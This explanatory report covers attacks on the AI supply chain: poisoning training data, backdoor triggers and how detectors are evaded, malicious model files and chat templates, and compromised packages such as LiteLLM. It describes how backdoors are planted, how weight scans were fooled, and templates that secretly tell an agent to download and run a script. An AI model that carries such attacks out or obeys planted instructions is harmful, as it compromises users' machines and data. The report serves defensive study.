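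Attackers can poison a language model's training data at several stages. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, uses text from the open web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to poison it. Fine-tuning uses much smaller sets of examples, often from contractors or a company's own records, which fewer outsiders can reach. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned 2% of the examples used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, adding a fixed phrase to each request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The attack succeeded on over 90% of requests with the phrase and almost none without it.

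Poisoned documents in the retailer's retrieval store do not change the model's weights. The assistant misbehaves only when the software fetches such a document, and deleting the document ends the attack. Agents that save notes for later have a similar weakness. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), 98% of attacks on undefended agents got malicious text into the agent's memory, and about 60% took effect later. Two agents that rewrote material before saving it kept the malicious text less often. A poisoned training document is harder to remove once the model is finished, and the developer may have to train the model again.

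### Buying expired web domains

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could tamper with the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether that was realistic in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Most of the ten public image datasets they studied are too large or legally awkward to distribute as files. Instead, the dataset's maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Although the list stays fixed, whoever controls an address can change the image found there.

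When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, the domain expires and anyone can buy it. For $60, the researchers could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images it lists. They bought several expired domains from each dataset and served an error message in place of any picture. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

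The researchers then tested the effects of such control on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials. Replacing the same number made a safety filter flag a chosen image as obscene more than 90% of the time. Because the researchers could not alter the captions, they bought access to pictures whose existing captions suited the purpose.

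Wikipedia was vulnerable to a different attack, which relied on timing. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia took on a published schedule and in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even after volunteers reversed it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, although they expected account bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

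The maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program that discards any image whose hash no longer matches. This stops the expired-domain attack but also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Three datasets that appeared after the researchers first released their findings had no hashes. Neither a hash nor a signature on the whole dataset protects against an image that was already malicious when the maintainer first listed it.

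For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested capturing articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors finish their corrections. They calculated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would let the snapshot account for 90% of reversed edits, up from 50%.

Attackers may not need to buy anything to poison pre-training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can do it through public discussion areas on other people's websites. They also developed a way to estimate how much of the poisoned text survives crawling and cleaning, which earlier studies had mostly ignored.

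### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest pre-training experiments up to then on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), they trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computation.

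The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of clean text. This made 24 combinations, and they trained each one three times, for a total of 72 models.

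To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so it is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. At every model size, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

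The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Dividing by each model's training text gives the share:

| Model | Training tokens | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the attack depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of this length. Under that assumption, larger training sets offer some protection because an attacker has to write and place more poisoned documents. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, the attacker's work stays about the same as training sets grow,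 while the number of websites where the documents can be placed increases.

Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to check this with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They found the same in fine-tuning, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for 80% success, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

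Anthropic argued that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty has always been getting any document into the training set. If only 1 in 100 poisoned pages survives crawling and cleaning, an attacker must publish 25,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. Publishing that many is harder to do unnoticed, but still possible with a program that writes them.

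### Whether backdoors survive later training

The study has clear limits. The attack made models write gibberish, which is disruptive but doesn't steal anything, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The researchers also tested the main models straight after pre-training, before the further training a developer would use to make them follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

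Souly and colleagues tested something like safety training by fine-tuning models with the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. Fifty to 100 examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor much less effective, and 2,000 examples reduced attack success almost to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But this training directly targeted the planted behaviour. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so they might weaken a backdoor that produces harmful answers even if they don't know its trigger. They would have no particular reason to train against a backdoor that approves refunds.

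In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then turned each model into an agent that types commands on a computer through three further stages of training on clean data only. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could occur on that company's computers without the attacker's help.

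The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts is generous to the attacker, since a success rate as low as 0.35% per attempt can produce a score of 10.5%. But an attacker might well get that many chances against a widely used agent. Models trained without poisoned documents never issued the command. The most effective poisoned documents described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. They worked far better than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could recognise more easily.

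This answers one objection to the 250-document study, because the backdoor led to a harmful action and survived clean training. It does not show that 250 documents would be enough to cause such an action, since the 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string, and Hu and colleagues trained that version once. They also trained all their models on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

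They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since success rose with model size. Results for backdoors that attackers plant during fine-tuning are less consistent. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), one kind of backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect after further fine-tuning in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4% in a related model with 1.5 billion. The retailer's own fine-tuning might therefore remove a backdoor from a downloaded model or leave it almost intact.

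### Filtering the training data

Developers already filter web text for quality, and a filter that removes gibberish would probably have caught many of the documents in the 250-document study. Poison written as ordinary prose is harder to find. If 250 documents are enough and 100 are too few, a developer would have to remove 90% of an attacker's 1,000 documents to be reasonably safe, or 99% of 10,000. The filter must also flag very few harmless pages, because wrongly flagging even 0.1% of a billion pages leaves a million to check or throw away.

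The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that organisations take data from reputable sources, test it in isolation before use, and train several models on different parts of the data to see whether one behaves differently. Comparing models could expose a poisoned batch, but only if the test inputs happen to contain the trigger. It also multiplies the cost of training, and the agencies accept that it may not be practical for lower-risk systems.

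Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to choose their documents first, and defenders can then inspect both the data and the finished model. That is true for a developer who has kept the data, but the retailer would have to look for a backdoor in the weights alone.

### Looking for triggers in a finished model

In 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme called TrojAI. Its organisers built large sets of clean and backdoored models and challenged outside teams to tell them apart (Resilience Media, 2026).

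One method is to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the tester takes each possible label *c* in turn and looks for a small patch *m* that turns clean pictures into *c*, by minimising

average of *L*(*f*(*x* ⊕ *m*), *c*) + λ‖*m*‖

where λ sets how heavily the search penalises large patches. If a tiny yellow square turns everything into a speed-limit sign while every other label needs a patch the size of the picture, the tester has good reason to suspect a backdoor. But clean models also have weak spots of this sort, for much the same reasons that adversarial examples exist, so the search can find a "trigger" that nobody planted.

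Language models are harder to search for triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and the tester usually does not know what the backdoor does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announces research on a scanner that avoids trying every phrase. Models memorise some of their training data, so the scanner has the suspect model write text freely, which may reproduce the poisoned examples. Its developers told The Hacker News (2026) that it relies on three signals of how triggers change a model's internal behaviour and that it has a low false-alarm rate.

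The scanner's false-alarm rate would have to be very low for it to be useful on a model hub. If 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that caught 90 of them and had a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag about 1,000 clean models.

The shortcut also works only if the model will repeat the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free writing on a model whose backdoor was triggered by meaning rather than a set phrase. It responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional series. Only 1 of 512 samples was related to the trigger, and that sample would not have activated the backdoor. Longer or more numerous samples might do better, since these were only 30 tokens long, and the test covered only this step of the scanner.

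In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for triggers by scanning a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The scan compares the strength of possible trigger tokens in the weights. It seemed promising, correctly identifying part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then tried to evade the scan by keeping the backdoor out of the layers it reads and filling those layers with noise. The scan found none of 16 triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time on the eight models with added noise. Defences against prompt injection had failed in the same way when attackers designed inputs to evade them.

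### Watching a model's internal activity

Another approach is to monitor the running model for the internal activity that a trigger causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler signals, on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The triggers made the models switch from English to French or German. Some signals separated prompts with triggers from other prompts almost perfectly, and suppressing certain signals also suppressed the switch. But the researchers already knew the triggers. The retailer would have to find the right signals without any examples of the trigger, which is much harder.

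A backdoor may also be hard to distinguish from a model's normal activity. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten components most involved in a language trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The two sets shared between three and six components (overlap scores of 0.18 to 0.43), so removing those that carry the trigger could damage the model's ordinary command of languages. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a detector of the model's working language still indicated English through most of the later layers, even though the trigger was already going to change the output. A defence that checked those layers for signs of another language would therefore have missed the trigger.

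### Why a clean test proves little

Without a detector that works on unknown triggers, the retailer might test the model on thousands of customer questions, but this only limits the likely failure rate on similar questions drawn at random. If nothing goes wrong in *n* random questions, the retailer can be 95% confident that this rate is below about 3/*n*, or 0.1% for 3,000 questions. If the trigger appears in one ordinary message in a billion, a test of a million messages has a 99.9% chance of missing it, yet an attacker who knows the trigger can use it whenever he wants.

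Ordinary measures of quality don't help much in detecting poisoning either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Their agents also never issued the malicious command on a separate set of ordinary computer tasks. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controls on what an agent may do, such as a list of permitted commands or human approval for risky ones. As with prompt injection, these controls can block a harmful command but not a false statement to a customer.

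### Whether poisoning is already happening

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners state that adversaries "are already poisoning AI training data", citing earlier joint reporting. They add that research from 2025 found several organisations that had been victims. Their guidance names no victim, dataset or model.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks and found none. They searched two image datasets for domains whose owners and pictures had both changed. The one suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator serving advertisements. This is weak evidence of safety, because the search covered only one method of attack, is now several years old and did not include the text that language models learn from.

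The agencies' claim is plausible, given how little it costs to publish a poisoned page, and they may have intelligence that they cannot release. But the claim could mean that someone published malicious text that no developer collected, got it into a dataset without affecting any model, or planted a backdoor that works. Organisations that report poisoning in a survey may also be counting bad data that nobody tampered with. The experiments make a working backdoor in a commercial model believable, but the guidance includes no case that outsiders could check. To confirm a backdoor, investigators would need the poisoned documents, proof that the developer trained on them, and a trigger that sets off the behaviour in the finished model but not in a version trained without those documents.

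## Malicious files and impersonated models on model-sharing sites

The model the retailer downloaded could do harm even if its weights were clean, because a model file, or another file that comes with it, can contain an ordinary malicious program. The program would run on the retailer's machine and could steal passwords or customer records. These attacks are better documented than poisoned commercial models because researchers can download the files and analyze them.

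### How a model becomes a file

A running model's weights are held in memory as tensors, which are large tables of numbers. To share the model, the developer writes these tables to disk as one long sequence of bytes, a step called serialisation. Anyone who loads the model reverses this step. The loader needs little besides the numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of two-byte weights, it needs the table's name, its dimensions, the type of number, and where in the file its 33,554,432 bytes begin and end.

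Many developers have saved models with pickle, a Python module that can save almost any object. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, puts pickle files inside a container. A pickle file contains a short program for rebuilding the saved object, with steps such as "create a list" or "call this function with these arguments", and Python runs this program when it loads the file. An attacker can therefore include a step that gives commands to the operating system, which run as soon as someone loads the file, before they use the model.

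Hugging Face's safetensors format closes this route because it holds only the weights and a block of descriptive text, with no place for instructions. PyTorch has also become safer. It now loads only weights by default, and if a user turns pickle loading on, it permits only functions from a fixed list. But a model also needs settings and supporting code, and attackers can use those.

| Route | When it takes effect | Does safetensors stop it? |
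|---|---|---|
| Pickle instructions | On loading | Yes |
| Loader script | When the user runs the script | No |
| Configuration metadata | On loading, with a vulnerable library | No |
| Chat template | When someone sends the model a message | No |
| Program added after the weights | When something else extracts and starts it | Yes |
| Program hidden inside the weights | When something else extracts and starts it | No |
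| Behaviour that appears after quantisation | When someone runs the quantised copy | No |

### A false copy of an OpenAI model

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The retailer might well want to use it to clean old support conversations before fine-tuning on them. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation of it among Hugging Face's top trending models. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but changed the instructions to tell users to start the model by running a script.

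The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, the command led in several steps to a program that collected saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, screenshots and session cookies. A session cookie lets a thief enter an account the victim has already logged in to, without the password or a second check. Because the command was on another site, the attackers could replace it without changing the repository. A scan of the files on Hugging Face could have found the code that fetched the command, but not the program that stole the data.

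No file format would have protected users, since they ran the script themselves. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under a different account, with names based on well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. That account had uploaded them two weeks earlier with a nearly identical script.

### Settings that run as code

Unit 42 found flaws that required even less of the victim. They were in three open-source libraries: NeMo, which NVIDIA develops for building many kinds of AI model; Uni2TS, which Salesforce uses for forecasting; and FlexTok, which researchers at Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne wrote for images. Each library read a model's settings from its metadata and passed them to Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. Hydra built any component the settings named.

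The libraries' developers expected the name of a harmless model component, but Hydra also accepts the name of any Python function, including functions that run arbitrary code. An attacker could have published an "improved" version of a popular model with altered settings that ran code when someone loaded the model with a vulnerable library. Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors files. A company that insisted on this safer format would still have been exposed, because the dangerous text was in a separate settings file or, with FlexTok, sometimes in the safetensors file's metadata.

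Unit 42 notified the developers in April 2025. FlexTok's researchers fixed their code in June, Salesforce fixed its code at the end of July, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. NeMo's flaw seems to have existed since at least 2020, and by January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in NeMo's format. Unit 42 had found no malicious use of any of the flaws by December 2025.

All three repairs use a list of permitted components. Hydra's maintainers instead wrote a list of forbidden functions, which Unit 42 considers trivial to evade because a Python program can reach the same function under several names. With a permitted list, the library rejects any name that isn't on it.

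More such flaws are likely. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face. Almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way, though Unit 42 did not claim that all of these are vulnerable. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes another flaw in how NeMo reads saved models, and NVIDIA has fixed that one too.

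### Chat templates and the November 2026 trojan

A small program called a chat template assembles the sequence of tokens that a language model reads before each reply. In GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, the template is in the same file as the weights, while in other formats it is usually in a separate file.

In July 2025, Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described how an attacker could hide instructions in a template. Much of the software for GGUF models runs templates in a restricted engine, where they cannot run operating system commands but can still add text to the conversation that the user never sees. Whenever a message contained a certain odd phrase, a template in the retailer's copy could add an instruction to approve the refund. This backdoor would require no training, and the weights would exactly match those of an unmodified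 copy. But it would be far easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because a template is short and people can read it.

Attackers were using such templates by November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

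One account, Mir2k, had uploaded two models with a Windows trojan added after the weights. The trojan gives an attacker remote control of a computer. GGUF software reads only the parts of the file that the header lists, so it ignored the trojan and the models worked normally. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the models' harmless templates with versions that made the models begin every answer with a line of commands. If a user pasted that line into a Windows command window, the commands extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not infect anyone.

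Düzgün found that the Mir2k files contained the trojan from the day of upload and that only the template changed. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November therefore has the trojan on disk, but without the text that would lead them to start it. The new template reached only people who downloaded or updated the model afterwards, because a downloaded file does not change by itself. Some press accounts misreport this. For example, 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, writes that the files were completely clean at first.

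The other account, timdedid, targeted agents. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it secretly. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads, according to the report itself, and one person can download a model several times. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to the Mir2k models, whose trap had been active for only about a day by then. Nobody has established how many computers the attackers infected.

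Both accounts advertised "uncensored" models, whose training to refuse harmful requests has been removed. Demand has grown quickly. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The original developers rarely release such models, so people who want one usually have to trust a stranger.

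### Hiding things in the weights

Attackers can also hide a program in a model's weights. Düzgün traces the idea to *EvilModel*, a 2021 study in which researchers wrote malware into the lowest binary digits of the weights, where changes barely affect the model. The Mir2k trojan is 11.47 megabytes, or about 92 million binary digits. Stored one digit per weight, it would occupy only about 1% of the weights in a 9-billion-parameter model. Safetensors would accept the result, since every altered weight is still a valid number. But software never runs weights as a program, so the attacker must also get the victim to run code that extracts the malware. Scanners have a better chance of recognising this code than the malware hidden in the weights.

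Quantisation gives attackers a subtler method. If software rounds weights to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can choose rounded weights that make the model misbehave, then adjust the full-precision weights, within the ranges that round to the same values, until the original model behaves well. Earlier attacks worked on simple rounding. *Mind the Gap*, by Egashira, Staab and colleagues, presents the first attack on the more complex methods that GGUF uses. In such an attack, the volunteer who quantised the retailer's copy could have unknowingly turned an apparently good model into a malicious one. The retailer should therefore test the copy it will run, even if the original has passed its tests.

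### What hub scanners miss

Hugging Face uses Picklescan to look for dangerous functions in pickle files and also shows results from outside scanning companies. Its virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A 9-billion-parameter model takes up about 4.5 GB at four bits per weight, so the scan probably skipped at least one of the Mir2k files. The timdedid models were much smaller, but they contained no malicious program for a virus scanner to recognise. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus software and pickle scanners flagged none of the live files.

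Scanners built to detect pickle attacks have also missed some. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models, apparently online for more than eight months, that opened a connection letting an outsider control the computer that loaded them. The security company ReversingLabs found the models and discovered that the attackers had deliberately damaged the pickle files. Python runs a pickle file step by step, so the malicious step ran before Python reached the damage. Picklescan reported an error at the damaged point and failed to flag the dangerous function. Hugging Face removed the models and improved Picklescan.

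A year later, Ali (2026) reported a similar attack in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. The model had been online for three days, and each of the hub's scanners had either passed it or not yet examined it. Clean results from several scanners may be little more reassuring than a clean result from one, because the scanners may miss the same files. If four scanners each missed 10% of malicious files, and their misses were independent, all four would miss only 1 malicious file in 10,000. But if all four look for dangerous code, they will all miss a template that contains only misleading text.

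Model-sharing hubs do not always remove models they flag as unsafe. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described a flagged model that anyone could still download.

These cases show that misses happen but not how often, and the published totals do not give a rate. InstaTunnel's *Model Weight "Mirror Squatting"* (2026), a blog post, relays a count by the scanning company Protect AI of 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 4.47 million model versions by April 2025. These are alarms, and the count does not show how many came from real attacks. *Canary*, an audit of chat templates, claims to have found 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, or about one in 7,700, with no false alarms. Düzgün's scan of 572,184 templates found a rate of about one in 114,000. The two may have used different definitions, since *Canary* looks for any template that secretly changes what a model says.

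Neither audit can give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many malicious templates it overlooked. A hub could estimate its own scanners' miss rate by planting harmless files built like known attacks and counting how many they miss. False alarms would matter just as much, as they do for backdoor scanners. At one false alarm per 10,000 clean repositories, a scan as large as Düzgün's would produce about 330.

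### Popular models and trusted names

People who cannot inspect a model often judge it by its popularity. Pillar Security says GGUF users assume a model with thousands of downloads is safe because others are using it. The fake Privacy Filter repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considers the figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two auto-generated patterns.

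Attackers have faked popularity on a much larger scale. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports a campaign in which accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, gave one another about 340,000 stars. The campaign also used 3,501 pages on Hugging Face to lead people to malware. Even genuine downloads are weak evidence that a model is safe, because most people who download a model never look inside it, and its owner can change the files afterwards.

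Model names on Hugging Face can mislead users. The site identifies a model by an account name and a model name, and anyone can use a famous name for the second part. According to ThreatRoundup, Mir2k created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, presumably to attract searches once the real ones came out. Users can avoid most misleading repositories by following a link from the developer's website. A developer's signature on the file would be a stronger check.

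An attacker might also take over a name that people already trust. Programs often fetch a model by its account and model names, and download whatever is stored there. If the owner deleted the account and the hub let someone else register its name, the new owner could upload a malicious model under the old name, and every program that still requested it would download the replacement. Carlini and colleagues exploited the same weakness when they bought expired web domains that image datasets still listed.

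A hub can prevent this by never reissuing a deleted name. The retailer can protect itself by having its software request one exact version, using an identifier computed from the files and their history. A new owner could not practically reproduce that identifier with different files, so the download would fail. The same precaution would have kept out Mir2k's later template, but not the trojan, which was already in the first version.

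### Who checks a model, and who pays

Outside researchers discovered the fake Privacy Filter and the November models, and Hugging Face then disabled them. This division of work makes some sense, since security firms know malware and Hugging Face can remove files. But the firms choose what to examine, and many sell scanners, so they benefit from alarming headlines. Unit 42's account of the library flaws, for instance, recommends Palo Alto Networks' own products.

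Hugging Face is the only party that can check every upload before anyone downloads it. It could not do this by hand, because at two hours per repository, 3.27 million repositories would take about 6.5 million hours, or roughly 3,600 people working for a year. Leaving the checks to downloaders would duplicate work. If 2,000 companies each reviewed the same model for two hours, they would take 4,000 hours to do a job that one of them could do. The hub could reasonably scan everything automatically, hold new or altered files until the scans finish, and reserve human reviewers for models that are spreading fast. It would also need to show users the settings and templates. Unit 42 found that Hugging Face did not make the metadata behind the three library flaws easy to see and did not mark such files as potentially unsafe.

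Uploaders know how they made a file and could publish the steps, but a malicious uploader can lie about them. Developers of loading software are easier to hold to account, and they can block dangerous settings for every user at once, as NVIDIA and Salesforce now do. Companies that download a model decide what it may access on their networks. KIberblick advises companies to approve one version, distribute that exact file internally and repeat the checks for every update.

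Each party can easily assume that another has checked the file. The hub may show a scan result and leave the decision to the user, who takes "no issue" as approval. The volunteer who quantises a model may trust the original, and the retailer may trust the volunteer because thousands of others have. If the file is malicious, most of the immediate loss falls on whoever ran it. HiddenLayer told victims of the false Privacy Filter to wipe the computer, replace every password and access key stored on it, and move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet. If the retailer's machine also held customer records, customers who had no part in choosing the model would share the loss.

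Removing a model from the hub does not delete copies elsewhere. KIberblick confirmed on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five models, but found a file identical to one of them still available on Ollama, another model-sharing service, where it had 173 downloads. Companies also keep copies in private collections, which the operators of a public hub cannot search.

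## Compromised software packages and agent tools

The retailer's engineers chose their model, but they have probably never heard of most of the software that runs it. They install packages, which are bundles of other people's code, from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The installer also fetches every package that those packages depend on. The package LiteLLM, for example, lets a program send requests to models from many companies through one interface. It had 95 million downloads in a month, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). Some of its users never chose it, because agent frameworks and other tools install it automatically.

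Small risks add up over a long list of packages. If the assistant depends on 300 packages, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a malicious release in a given year, the chance of at least one such release that year is about 26%. The retailer would be harmed only if it installed that release before the registry removed it.

### How one stolen key leads to more

An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, usually to compile something. It can also contain code that runs when a program imports the package. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) found malicious code that ran on import in packages from AsyncAPI, a widely used set of programming tools, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it.

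This code usually has the same access as the person or server that runs it. A developer's laptop often holds cloud passwords, keys for paid models and publishing tokens, which let software release new versions of the developer's packages. Build servers, which test and publish software automatically, may hold the same kinds of secrets.

Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), appeared on npm in September 2025. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how the worm steals a publishing token, lists every package the token can reach, adds malicious code to each and publishes the results. When other developers install the new versions, the worm steals their tokens too.

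How far such a worm spreads depends heavily on how quickly the registry removes infected packages. Suppose one publisher's infected packages get *v* installations an hour and stay online for *t* hours, and a share *q* of installations exposes the token of a new publisher. Each infected publisher then infects *R* = *vtq* others on average. With 100 installations an hour, three hours online and a share of 1%, *R* is 3, and the fourth round of infections reaches 81 publishers. If the registry removes the packages after 20 minutes, *R* falls to 1/3 and the worm tends to die out. Real publishers vary widely, and one very popular package can expose many tokens within minutes.

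### LiteLLM, March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws. Attackers had already compromised Trivy when LiteLLM's build server ran it. As LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer understand it in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the server did not require a particular version of Trivy, and all the build steps shared one environment. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so Trivy could read them even though it did not need them.

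On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, with malicious code in the part that runs LiteLLM as a server. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded version 1.82.8, which added a file that ran whenever Python started, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, and other secrets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, the code read every secret it could reach and tried to install a back door on each server.

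FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its own product, discovered the attack because the attackers had made a mistake. One of its engineers was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with a plug-in that had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malicious file started a second Python process, which ran the same file and started another, until the computer crashed. The malware might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had worked as intended. The engineer investigated with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI. Someone then used the project owner's account to close the public discussion of the problem, and hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

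Accounts differ on how long people could download the bad versions. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but Integrity360 (2026), a security company, puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check, and that later cutoff is safer to use.

The attackers uploaded both versions directly to PyPI and left the public source code unchanged, so a customer who reviewed that code would have found nothing wrong. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software and everything it needs, were not affected, because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies. LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant and stopped releasing new versions until it had rebuilt its publishing system. It released a clean version on 30 March.

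### The worm of May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript packages for building websites, and one of them has more than 12 million downloads a week. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) relays TanStack's explanation, which involves a weakness in how the project automated its work on GitHub. The attackers did not steal a publishing token beforehand.

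Anyone could propose a change to TanStack's code. The attackers' proposal triggered an automated job that could write to a cache of files the project reused to save time, and they put malicious files there. Akamai reports that about eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, and the normal release process loaded the files. The attackers' code then took a temporary credential from the server's memory and used it to publish malicious packages. The packages carried valid provenance attestations because the project's real release process had published them.

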